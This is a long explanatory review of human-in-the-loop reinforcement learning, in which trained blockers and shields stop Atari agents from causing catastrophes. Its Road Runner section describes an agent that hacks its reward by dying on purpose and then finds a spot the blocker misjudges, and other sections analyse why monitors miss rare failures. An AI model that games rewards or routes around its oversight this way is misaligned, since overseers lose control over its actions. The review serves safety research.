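The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to react. Saunders and colleagues say this rules out tasks that are inherently fast. A computer task can be slowed down, but then the agent may take too long to learn. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders notes that driving is already difficult because safety drivers can struggle to spot a problem in time. His example of a better use is a chatbot that occasionally proposes offensive replies. A reviewer can check each reply before anyone else sees it, and a short delay does little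 harm.

The agent may also be able to affect the overseer. Saunders thinks HIRL could still apply if the overseer can block every action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with their means of communication. But manipulation is much harder to recognise than a paddle that is too low.

Finally, the dangerous situations have to come up while the human is still watching. If some appear only late in training, the human must either stay throughout or have a reliable way of knowing when to come back.

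### The framework behind HIRL

HIRL grew out of a more general proposal, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, January 2017), whose co-authors included Stuhlmüller and Evans. The paper described a "protocol program" that sits between the agent and its environment. A human can use it to change the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives or the actions that reach the environment, without access to the agent's code.

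A grid containing lava pits illustrates blocking. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program sends nothing to the environment. It gives the agent a reward of −200 or worse and returns the same state, as if the agent had not moved. The program also stores the blocked action in a table, so the human can leave after the agent has tried each catastrophic action once. Sending nothing only works if the environment stays the same while the agent chooses again. In Pong the ball keeps moving, so some action has to replace the blocked one.

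Abel and colleagues also proved that an overseer with imperfect knowledge can block bad actions without ever blocking the best one. Suppose the human has an estimate Q_H of the true Q-function Q\*, and every estimate is within β of the truth. The program then blocks an action a if

Q_H(s, a) < max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

Suppose β is 5 points, so the program blocks any action that the human estimates at more than 10 points below the top estimate. The best action always stays available, because even if the human underestimates it by 5 and overestimates another by 5, it trails by at most 10. In the worst case, the best action is worth 100 and the human estimates it at 95, while an action worth 80 gets an estimate of 85 and also passes. A permitted action can therefore be at most 4β, or 20 points, worse than the best.

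According to the formal statement, the agent's whole policy stays within 4β of optimal, but the proof only covers individual actions. An agent that lost 4β at every step could fall short of optimal by as much as 4β/(1 − γ), which is 400β when γ is 0.99. The result is still strong enough for catastrophes, since the program blocks any action whose value is more than 4β below that of the best action. But the program needs a numerical estimate for every action, whereas an overseer in HIRL only has to say yes or no.

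In the accompanying experiment, a program did the blocking instead of a human. The researchers used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. The program blocked any action that would break the speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unblocked agent performed almost as well as the blocked one, averaged over 16 trials. But its total return over the whole period was around five times worse because of what it lost while learning.

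An appendix proposed replacing the table with a classifier when there are too many states to list, a plan HIRL put into practice six months later. It warned that the human might have to watch for a very long time, that some dangers need blocking well in advance, and that the agent's changing behaviour undermines any guarantee about the classifier. *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, 2017), a poster from the same month, outlined the same plan and listed its problems as "efficiency, robust generalization".

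### A safety driver that takes over

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, had already trained a network on human-labelled examples to recognise danger. Their agent learned to steer a car from the screen images of a racing game, Assetto Corsa, at a fixed 50 km/h with no other traffic. Their "safety network" scored only the state of the car, not a proposed action. When the score fell below a threshold, a separate safe policy, trained to imitate about two hours of human play, took over until the car was out of danger.

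The instructor produced the dangerous examples on purpose by alternating between normal driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. This is much quicker than waiting for the agent to get into trouble, and no human has to supervise the reinforcement learning. Creating dangerous situations is fine in a game, but for a real car it would require a closed track or a good simulator.

The following table gives the average number of accidents per epoch of 15,000 frames.

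| Epochs | Agent starting from random weights | Agent starting from the imitation policy | Same, with safety module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 116.6 | 67 | 47 |
| 3–12 | 104.7 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
| 12–39 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 36.1 |
| 39–120 | 41 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

Over the whole run, the averages imply about 3,400 accidents with the safety module and 6,200 without it. That is a useful reduction, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv weren't aiming for zero. One likely reason accidents still happened is that the safe policy imitated a human driver imperfectly, so giving it control didn't guarantee a safe outcome.

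A policy that keeps control for several seconds can, in principle, recover from situations that no single action would fix. HIRL replaces only one action at a time, but it interferes less because the agent can still take any action the blocker classifies as safe.

### Learning from what the human does instead

HIRL's blocker learns which actions the human rejected, but not how to do the task well. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) used interventions to teach the task itself. A person first demonstrated how to land a simulated drone on a small platform, and the agent learned to imitate the demonstrations. The agent then flew the drone while the person watched and took over with a joystick whenever it went wrong. The agent added those corrections to its training data and updated its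 policy during the session.

Four people each trained agents in this way. After 20 episodes, half demonstrations and half interventions, the agents landed successfully in 90% of tests and had needed 38% less human data than agents trained on 20 demonstrations, which succeeded in 76%. Goecks and colleagues explain that demonstrations mostly follow a smooth path to the platform, so an agent that drifts off it has no example of how to recover unless interventions provide one.

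The study had only four participants, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The method also has no blocker, so a human has to watch for as long as the agent might fail, which the researchers list as a limitation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) later added a reinforcement learning stage after the demonstrations and interventions so the agent could keep improving from rewards.

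## Simple catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders that would be easy for a classifier to learn. In Pong, the catastrophe was entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The normal game has no rule against this, so an agent loses no points for doing it.

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind three defensive barriers. The catastrophe was defined as shooting one of those barriers. This is usually bad play anyway, although a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The agent didn't seem to use that trick, and blocking it did not hurt the agent's performance.

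The Pong agent used A3C with a memory of earlier frames. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that picks the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another. This makes it less prone to overestimating action values. Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

### A penalty without a blocker

The reward-shaping baseline is a tougher comparison. A human first oversaw this agent and blocked every catastrophe, as in HIRL. After that, the agent could cause catastrophes but was penalized for each one. It was bound to cause some, though ideally a large enough penalty would make it stop after a few.

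In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score any agent achieved, so entering the zone could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low level and showed no sign of reaching zero.

The Space Invaders baseline was weaker because the Double DQN clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The penalty for a catastrophe was therefore no larger than the reward for hitting one alien. An agent that shot through a barrier and soon hit two aliens still gained reward overall, so it could keep causing catastrophes without having forgotten what it had learned. Saunders and colleagues suggest changing DQN to handle rewards of very different sizes, but they warn that extreme penalties may still be hard for deep reinforcement learning.

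The charts in the 2018 conference version by Saunders and colleagues suggest that the baseline did far worse in Space Invaders than in Pong. The scale for total catastrophes goes up to 80 over 16 million frames for Pong, and up to 180,000 over 7 million frames for Space Invaders. The clipped penalty probably explains much of that gap, although the two catastrophes also differ in how easily an agent can cause them by accident.

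### How much zero catastrophes can prove

HIRL agents had no catastrophes in either game and learned to play well. Their rewards also rose faster than the baseline's. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, which they had thought might happen.

The reward comparison probably exaggerates how much better the HIRL agents played. A game of Pong can't end with a score below −21, and Space Invaders has no negative scores, but the reward charts go down to −30 and −400. The plotted rewards therefore seem to include the penalties, which would let an agent improve its reward just by attempting fewer catastrophes.

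Sixteen million frames of Pong without a catastrophe is also limited evidence that the blocker is reliable, because a frame only tests the blocker if the agent proposes a catastrophic action. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it proposed one about every 100,000 frames, or roughly 160 times in 16 million frames. A blocker that missed 1% of catastrophic actions would still have a one-in-five chance of stopping all 160. The agent proposed them more often early in training, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than this, but it can't show that the error rate is as tiny as it would need to be to prevent real catastrophes.

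### Why the penalised agent kept making the same mistake

The Pong agent might have kept causing catastrophes because A3C picks its actions partly at random, or because further training made it forget the penalty.

To find out, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe, as a measure of how many it would have caused without the blocker. They tested the agent with and without random choice, and with learning on and off. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

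| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probability | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With learning on, the rate rose from 0.012 to 0.079 when random choice was removed. It should have fallen if random choice were the main cause. The standard error of the difference is √(0.004² + 0.017²), or about 0.017, so the rise is nearly four standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

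Switching off learning reduced the rate of attempted catastrophes for both agents. For the agent that always took its most probable action, the rate fell from 0.079 to zero, a drop of more than four standard errors. For the ordinary agent, it fell from 0.012 to 0.003, a drop of only about 2.2 standard errors. Random choice also seems to matter a little, because the ordinary agent still attempted some catastrophes after learning stopped.

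These figures probably come from very few attempts. If attempts occur independently, an average three times its standard error implies about nine attempts, which is the case for both results from the agent that chose at random. The 0.079 implies about 22. A forgetful agent is also likely to make several attempts close together, which would make the averages even less certain. The standard error of zero is zero only because no attempts occurred, and the paper doesn't give the number of episodes.

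According to Saunders and colleagues, the results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting. They also found that after the ordinary agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent would probably repeat the mistake within a few opportunities.

Together, these results are good evidence that continued learning brings the mistake back. The usual explanation is that the agent forgets because it no longer sees examples of the penalty, but the results support this less strongly. Forgetting fits A3C well, since A3C stores no old experience, but a policy can also become unstable for other reasons, such as updates that are too large. A more direct test would have kept showing the agent old examples of the penalty to see whether the attempts stopped.

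Another odd result is that removing random choice made the agent worse. One possible reason is that an agent that chooses at random and is starting to forget to avoid a catastrophic action will sometimes try it while its probability is still low, and the penalty lowers that probability again. An agent that always takes its most probable action isn't penalized until the catastrophic action ranks first, and it may then repeat the action several times before training corrects it.

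### One blocker, several agents

Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong blocker on the decisions of a human overseeing one A3C agent. They then used it on A3C agents with different networks and settings, on a Double DQN agent, and on an A3C agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents could still master Pong.

The agent that had learned to seek out the zone provides the most demanding of these tests, because it presumably attempted many more catastrophes than the others, at least at first. But it had trained without a blocker, so it had no practice at getting past one. Pong's paddle also moves only up and down, so the screen looks much the same just before a catastrophe whichever agent is playing, apart from the ball and the opponent. Distributional shift between the agents was therefore probably small. A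 blocker did fail in Road Runner, where there was more variety and the agent could earn points by dying.

### The barriers the agent avoided

In Space Invaders, the penalty led the agent to avoid situations that would have provided examples needed to train the blocker. The agent stayed to the left of the barriers, where it could fire without a penalty, until Saunders and colleagues varied its starting position.

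Examples from the left barrier alone would probably not have been enough to train the blocker. Its filters can detect a barrier anywhere on the screen, but its later layers have separate weights for each position, and the weights for the other two barriers would have received little training.

Varying the start worked because the researchers noticed which examples were missing and could begin the game wherever they liked. They might have missed the gap if they had relied on held-out test examples, since those would also have come mostly from the left side. A researcher training a real robot might not know which situations it was avoiding, or might have no safe way to put it in them.

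### How hard the test was

Both catastrophes depend on a few positions on the screen. In Pong, a programmer could have prevented the catastrophe with a short rule about the paddle's vertical position. The experiment is still useful because the blocker had to learn that rule from images and human decisions. But the main reason to use a human overseer is that some harms are too varied for a programmer to write down, and neither game includes harms of that kind.

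The overseers, Saunders and Sastry, had helped design the experiment, so they knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe. They still had to correct the labels for Space Invaders by hand. People working from someone else's instructions would probably make more mistakes, but the experiments didn't include any such overseers.

Nobody compared the blocker with a fear model in these games either. Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three other Atari games, and the reward-shaping baseline had no classifier to detect danger before a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear could not have matched HIRL's record of zero catastrophes, since it needs catastrophes to learn from. But a fear model trained on the overseers' decisions might have reduced the forgetting, because it would have kept penalising the agent for approaching danger. Testing such a model would have shown how much of HIRL's success came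 from blocking rather than from having a good classifier.

The three-page conference version by Saunders and colleagues covers only Pong and Space Invaders and ends with optimism about more complex environments. The full paper also covers Road Runner and concludes that the method would not scale as it stood, so reading only the conference version gives too favourable an impression.

### Replications and later tests

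There seems to be no published replication of these results. *Complete Pong Experiments (A3C)*, an online log of an unpublished project, describes an attempt to rebuild the Pong experiment. It compared HIRL after 20,000 and 50,000 steps of oversight with an agent that had no blocker and one that had a perfect blocker. The researchers call the results preliminary, and in the log's description they say only that they expected longer oversight to lead to fewer catastrophes.

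*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), a follow-up, tested imperfect blockers in two small grid worlds. The blockers were trained on human interventions for only 1,000 steps and still made mistakes. The researchers used them with an ordinary policy-gradient agent and with a hybrid agent that also learned a model of its environment.

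| Agent, with a blocker | Catastrophes in 4×4 GridWorld | Catastrophes in Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 22 |

The hybrid agent had about one-seventh as many catastrophes as the other agent. If the blockers were equally accurate for both, the hybrid agent probably attempted fewer catastrophic actions. An imperfect blocker can therefore look much safer with one agent than with another, which makes the perfect transfer in Pong harder to generalise from.

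Later researchers also studied shielding, in which a program overrides actions that it predicts could break a safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in grid worlds with lava. Over five runs, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, much like the reward-shaping baseline in Pong. The shielded agents had only a few violations. Forgetting could explain the unshielded agent's violations, but the agent could also slip, and PPO, its learning algorithm, picks actions at random.

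*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) applied shielding to Atari. The researchers wrote a set of safety rules and checked five types of trained agent against them, including A3C and DQN. All five broke 24 of the rules, and only four rules held for every agent. A shield that looked three steps ahead was enough to prevent every violation of the rules the researchers considered simple. Those violations resemble locally avoidable catastrophes, and the shield needed no human labels. But it had to test actions in the game's own emulator before the agent took them, and no exact emulator exists for real-world tasks such as driving.

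In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built a shield that predicted violations using a learned model of the game and expert labels for unsafe states. When it predicted one, a separate policy trained for safety took over. In preliminary results on a small set of games, this reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested a newer version of their shield on Seaquest, where rules can depend on what happened earlier in the game. In one experiment, the agent could surface only when carrying a diver, and also had to avoid enemies and running out of oxygen. In another, it had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five runs of each, the shielded agent earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low rate of violations. But an agent without safety constraints also had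 a low rate in the first experiment, because following those rules is close to playing the game well. The 30-step rule is therefore a better test of the shield.

*Guardian* (2025) comes closer to testing a blocker again, because it includes a "Classifier Shield" among the methods it compares on Seaquest and four other Atari games. Its own method scored highest in all five. But its main measure was the final average score, and an agent can score highly while still causing many catastrophes, as the intrinsic fear results on Seaquest had already shown.

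## How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the third game that Saunders and colleagues tested, an agent could score more points by dying, and it eventually found a way to die that the blocker didn't stop. Agents in the other two games, Pong and Space Invaders, had little or nothing to gain from the catastrophe.

The player controls Road Runner, a cartoon bird who earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that is always chasing him. Road Runner loses lives mainly by touching the Coyote, which he can easily avoid on Level 1 by running away. The early draft in Evans's slides counted losing any life as a catastrophe, but the final paper counted only deaths on Level 1.

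### Why dying paid

If Road Runner dies at exactly the right moment, the player has to repeat part of Level 1. This helps an agent that hasn't mastered Level 2, because it scores more on the easier level. For example, if the repeated stretch is worth 1,000 points and the agent collects only 200 on Level 2 before it dies, it scores five times as much per life by repeating Level 1.

An agent that learned to play Level 2 well might score even higher, but it would score lower for a long time while it learned. An agent that reinforces whatever currently scores best is therefore likely to keep its existing strategy. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum and say that no human player would get stuck there. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post about a list of such tricks, instead says that the agent kills itself to avoid losing on Level 2, but losing there is bad for the agent only if it reduces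 the points it collects before it runs out of lives.

Researchers call this kind of trick a score exploit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) defines it as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective, and lists eight Atari games in which simple random exploration is enough to find one. The list includes Road Runner and Seaquest but doesn't describe the exploit in either game. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the death rate about the same.

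According to *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play. The best human demonstration in that study scored 20,200. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports scores of 243,026 for Agent57 and 999,999 for its own agent, compared with a human average of 7,845. We can't tell from these scores whether the agents were dying on purpose, since skill and the exploit both produce high scores.

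In most Atari games, safer agents tend to score higher. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* found a correlation of 0.69 between safety and reward. With the exploit, however, the agent dies more often as it gets better at earning points.

### The failure and the repair

The Road Runner agent used A3C. The penalty for a catastrophe was 15,000 points larger than the best score any agent had achieved without oversight, so dying could never be worthwhile if it was penalised. But in HIRL the agent is penalised only when the blocker intervenes. If the blocker missed a well-timed death, the agent kept the extra points without a penalty, so making the penalty larger would not have helped.

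The blocker seemed to work early in training, when the death rate was very low apart from a few spikes during which the agent's reward fell. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent to find out why. The blocker was still stopping the usual exploit, but the agent had discovered another one. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. In preliminary experiments, the agent had already found different ways past an even earlier blocker.

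They then looked for mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The table shows the average death rates they reported and how many deaths each rate would produce over 16 million frames.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Frames per death | Deaths in 16 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 | 80,000 |
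| Failed blocker | 0.002 | 500 | 32,000 |
| Blocker after the repair | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,600 |

The average for the failed blocker is well below the rate without oversight, even though the two were almost equal by the end, probably because the average includes the long period before the agent found the exploit. Not all of the 80,000 deaths without oversight were deliberate, since an agent that plays badly will often run into the Coyote by accident.

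The repair cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level, and the final rate was a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. But the goal was zero deaths, and there were still 1,600. The repaired blocker could also get worse with time. The previous version had looked good for 16 million frames before the agent found the corner, so a low death rate shows only that the agent hasn't found another exploit yet.

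### Unfamiliar screens or wrong labels?

Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed in the corner because the corner looks different from other positions on the screen. But they fixed most of the problem by correcting labels for the rest of the screen, without training the blocker on any new frames. That shouldn't have helped so much if the blocker had failed only because it had no training frames from the top of the screen.

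Wrong labels might therefore have been the main problem. An overseer who reacts a moment too late will label a fatal move as safe, and a network trained on enough of these labels will rate moves towards the Coyote as less likely to be dangerous. The failure would then be mostly due to human error, which a second overseer or a more careful check could have prevented. It would also be weaker evidence that blockers can't handle new situations.

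Both explanations could be partly right. Changing an old frame's label from safe to catastrophic gives the blocker a new example of a catastrophe. Perhaps a few of the 20,000 frames showed fatal moves near the top of the screen that the overseers had labelled as safe. Correcting them would have given the blocker its first examples of danger there. Better labels elsewhere may also have helped the network learn that the Coyote is dangerous wherever he is, including in the corner.

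The best way to improve the blocker depends on why it failed. If wrong labels caused the failure, it makes sense to spend more time checking the existing data. But if the data didn't include the corner, more checking wouldn't help, and a human would have to return to label what the agent does there.

Saunders and colleagues do not report running the repaired blocker on the recorded deaths in the corner, a simple test of whether it now blocked them. They also do not report testing the effect of adding frames from the corner while leaving the wrong labels alone.

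The agent found the corner through random exploration, so an agent trained again with the old blocker might not have found it, and some of the improvement after the repair could be luck. The blocker also had to leave the agent at least one move, so it couldn't have helped if every move in the corner was fatal by the time the Coyote arrived.

The repair probably left some wrong labels in place. Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so nobody could have examined each one. Saunders and colleagues compared the labels with the blocker's output and looked for disagreements. This is an efficient way to find isolated mistakes, but it can miss mistakes that the overseers made repeatedly, because the blocker may have learned to make them too. Some of the remaining deaths may have come from these errors.

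### The agent as a search for the blocker's errors

An adversarial example is an input that causes a classifier to make a mistake. Usually a person creates one on purpose, often by making changes to an image that are too small for a human to notice. Saunders and colleagues describe the Road Runner agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples. The agent doesn't need to know that the blocker exists for this to happen:

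1. While exploring, the agent sometimes tries moves that would kill it, in various places and at various times.
2. The blocker stops nearly all of these moves and penalises the agent, which makes the agent less likely to repeat them.
3. Eventually the blocker misses one, and the death happens to come at a moment that sends the agent back to repeat part of Level 1.
4. The agent earns more points than it expected, so the next updates make the moves that led there more likely. It returns to the same spot more often, and each success strengthens the habit.

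The blocker's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many deaths it will allow. If it recognises 999 out of 1,000 ways of dying, an agent that chooses among them at random will get past it about once in every thousand attempts, but an agent that has learned which one the blocker misses will get past it every time.

The earlier spikes in the death rate fit this explanation. The blocker was already missing some deaths before the 16-million-frame mark, but the agent's reward fell when they happened, and the spikes passed. Once the agent found a way of dying that earned points, it kept repeating it.

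This also helps explain why the Pong blocker stopped even the agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. Ordinary Pong gives no reward for entering the zone, so an agent that got past the blocker would have had no incentive to do it again.

Keeping the blocker fixed protected it from catastrophic forgetting, but in Road Runner this was also a weakness because the blocker could not learn from the deaths it had missed, while the agent could keep learning for millions of frames.

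The agent found something closer to distributional shift than to an adversarial example, though the latter name is only slightly misleading. The picture of Road Runner in the corner was not a subtly altered version of a familiar one, and a human overseer would have seen immediately that the Coyote was about to catch him. Unlike in ordinary distributional shift, however, the agent's reward was pushing it towards the situations that the blocker misjudged.

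### Reward hacking and the nearest unblocked strategy

The Road Runner agent's score exploit is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. In another well-known case, an agent in a speedboat-racing game collected points by repeatedly knocking over the same targets instead of finishing the race. A human overseer could try to prevent reward hacking by blocking the unwanted behaviour. But if a trained blocker takes over from the human and makes mistakes, an agent that keeps exploring may find a new version of the exploit that the blocker allows.

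OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* warns of a similar problem when a neural network has learned the reward, because adversarial examples in the network could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't match any reasonable goal. HIRL uses the game's ordinary score, but the blocker decides where the agent also receives a penalty, so the blocker's mistakes affect the reward too. In effect, the top right corner was a region where the agent could still gain reward by dying.

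The general name for this problem is the nearest unblocked strategy. In the article of that name on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, an AI's best option is X, and its designers add a penalty P that they think covers every version of X. The AI's next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. In Road Runner, X was the usual well-timed death, P was the blocker and its penalty, and X′ was the death in the corner.

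The behaviour that replaces a blocked one is often similar to it, because the blocked behaviour earned reward well and similar behaviour is likely to do so for the same reason. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes this problem for restrictions that people program into an AI. The Road Runner blocker learned its restriction from examples, but the agent still got around it.

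The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* also predicts this, arguing that a set of human-labelled examples is unlikely to cover every unwanted version of a behaviour. According to the article, the problem is likely wherever an AI searches for ways to achieve its goal and the range of possible behaviour is too complicated for people to describe every variation. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, someone could ban the centre square and check that no other square gives the same advantage.

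Road Runner, unlike noughts and crosses, has far too many possible screens to label. But "dying on Level 1" has an exact meaning, which real-world catastrophes often lack, and the Atari emulator reports how many lives are left. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* used this life counter to label deaths automatically. Saunders and colleagues could have used it to penalise every death on Level 1 that the blocker missed. This would not have prevented the first death in the corner, but it would have made the agent less likely to go back.

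A penalty might not have solved the problem completely, though. The reward-shaping baseline was penalised for its deaths in Road Runner but still got stuck at random times with a policy that made it die quickly. Outside games, there is also usually no counter that records every catastrophe. If people can't define the harm exactly, they can't add a reliable penalty for the cases the blocker misses, and an agent that benefits from those cases will keep returning to them until someone notices.

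## How much human time a reliable blocker would take

The Road Runner blocker learned from about 20,000 labelled frames, which weren't enough. More labels might have helped, but a person has to watch the agent to produce them. Saunders and colleagues derived a simple formula for the time this takes and concluded from it that their version of HIRL would not be feasible in more complex environments.

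### The cost formula

During the human oversight phase, the overseer judges every observation, meaning a screen together with the action the agent proposes. If each judgement takes t seconds on average and the blocker needs N observations, the total time is

C = t × N

Most of those observations are safe, and the blocker mainly lacks examples of catastrophes. Let N_cat be the number of catastrophic observations it needs, and let ρ be the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. The overseer then has to watch ρ observations for each catastrophic one, so N is ρ × N_cat and

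C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

The formula is true by definition for a finished experiment, but it becomes useful when one of the numbers changes. The time per judgement can fall by at most a factor of eight, because Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about 0.1 seconds. The number of catastrophes was small in Pong because the forbidden zone is a simple concept. The ratio varies far more than the time per judgement or the number of catastrophes.

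### Why a safer agent costs more

The ratio in Pong was low because an untrained agent keeps moving its paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned to avoid such a zone in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour days.

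An early draft in Evans's slides says the ratio rose to only about 10,000, which would mean 11 days. The higher figure fits the published measurements better. The trained agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. If an episode lasts about 1,000 frames, as one did in the draft, that is about one attempt every 83,000 frames.

The better an agent behaves, the more human time it takes to train its blocker. The blocker learns from the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, and if the agent makes half as many attempts per hour, a person must watch for twice as long to collect enough of them.

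A well-behaved agent may still need a blocker. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain its caution will carry over from the old environment to the new one, and an agent that keeps learning may also forget to be cautious. But at one attempt per 100,000 frames, the overseer would need to watch 12 million frames to see 120 attempts. That is three-quarters of the 16-million-frame run in Pong, so the blocker would have only the last quarter to supervise. The effort would make sense mainly if researchers could reuse the blocker on other agents.

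Self-driving cars show the same effect. According to Evans's slides, Google's cars had driven 3 million miles in 100,000 hours, an average of 30 miles an hour. At that speed, the cars went about 41 hours between interventions in 2015 and about 171 hours in 2016. Collecting 120 interventions would have taken roughly 5,000 hours in 2015 and 20,500 hours in 2016, which is about ten years of full-time work. Many of those interventions probably didn't prevent anything catastrophic, so collecting 120 real near-disasters would have taken longer.

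### Catastrophes that come late or stay out of sight

In all three Atari experiments, catastrophes could happen from the start of the game. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the overseer had needed to wait until the Road Runner agent reached Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues' main example of a danger that appears late in training is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a large set of rooms. Suppose that walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. The deep reinforcement learning agents of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge, and a person would have had to watch all of those frames. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more. One year is equivalent to 0.32 seconds per frame. At the 0.8 seconds per frame measured in Pong, it would take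 two and a half years, and Evans's slides give a figure of three years. All of these estimates are for watching without breaks.

In this example, the number of catastrophes hardly affects how much human time is needed. Even if the agent fell off the ledges in the first room thousands of times, the overseer would still have to stay to oversee the ledges in the last room.

A similar problem arose on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. The agent shot at the left barrier often enough to provide examples of catastrophes there, but waiting for it to shoot at the middle and right barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, about 16 times as long as the actual oversight phase. An average ratio for the whole game would not have shown that examples from those two barriers were missing.

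### Did HIRL save 125 hours or 500?

In the 2018 conference version of their paper, Saunders and colleagues estimate how much labour the blocker saved in Space Invaders. Labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and they write that "at this rate" supervising the 5 million frames the agent needed to reach its final performance would have taken 125 hours. These figures are inconsistent, because at 10,000 frames an hour, 5 million frames would take 500 hours.

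Frame skipping could explain the difference. The Space Invaders agent used a frameskip of 4, so it chose an action once every four frames. Five million game frames then contain 1.25 million decisions, which would take exactly 125 hours at 10,000 decisions an hour.

This works only if the 5 million counts game frames and the 40,000 counts decisions. The first is likely, because the full paper lists only 2.5 million training steps for this agent. The second is more doubtful. According to Evans's slides, the human blocked catastrophes for 10,000 to 20,000 frames in 4 hours. If the 40,000 were game frames, they would contain 10,000 decisions, which fits that range, and the answer would be 500 hours rather than 125. Either way, HIRL saved a great deal of labour, since 4 hours is about 3% of 125 and less than 1% of 500.

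The same uncertainty applies to Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 25 million decisions in 100 million frames. At 0.8 seconds each, a human would still need 231 days to review them.

### What a perfect test score proves

The human time counted so far is only for training the blocker. Someone also has to test whether it works, and for very low error rates testing takes far more examples than training.

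If a blocker's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all 120 catastrophes in a test set it never saw during training is (1 − p)¹²⁰, which is about 0.05 when p is 2.5%. From a perfect score on this test, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 2.5%. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

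A miss rate of 2.5% is much too high, because a blocker with that rate would let through about four of the trained agent's 160 or so attempts over the full Pong run.

To show that a blocker misses fewer than one catastrophe in 100,000, researchers would need 3/0.00001 = 300,000 test catastrophes with no misses. If the blocker missed one, they would need about 474,000. The table gives how long a person would have to watch Pong, day and night, at 0.8 seconds per observation.

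| Catastrophes needed | Beginner agent (ratio 166) | Agent that avoids the zone (ratio 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 120, to train the blocker | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 300,000, to show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 | 15 months | 760 years |

The 120 catastrophes in the Pong experiment don't establish that the miss rate was below 2.5%, because the blocker learned from them. If the researchers had held back 24 of them for testing and the blocker had caught them all, that would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 12%.

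The calculation also assumes that the test catastrophes are independent and similar to the ones the blocker will encounter later. Neighbouring frames in a game are almost identical, so 120 of them may show only a dozen different situations. If a Road Runner test set had contained no deaths in the top right corner, the blocker could have made no errors on it, however large the set was, and still failed in that corner.

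### Proposals for saving labour

Saunders and colleagues ended their paper with several ideas for reducing the human time. They didn't test any of them, but the formula helps show what each could achieve.

A blocker that learns from fewer labels needs a smaller N_cat. If a better network could learn the forbidden zone from 12 catastrophes instead of 120, the overseer in Pong would finish in 27 minutes. But testing would still take 300,000 catastrophes to prove a miss rate below one in 100,000, because that number doesn't depend on how the blocker learned.

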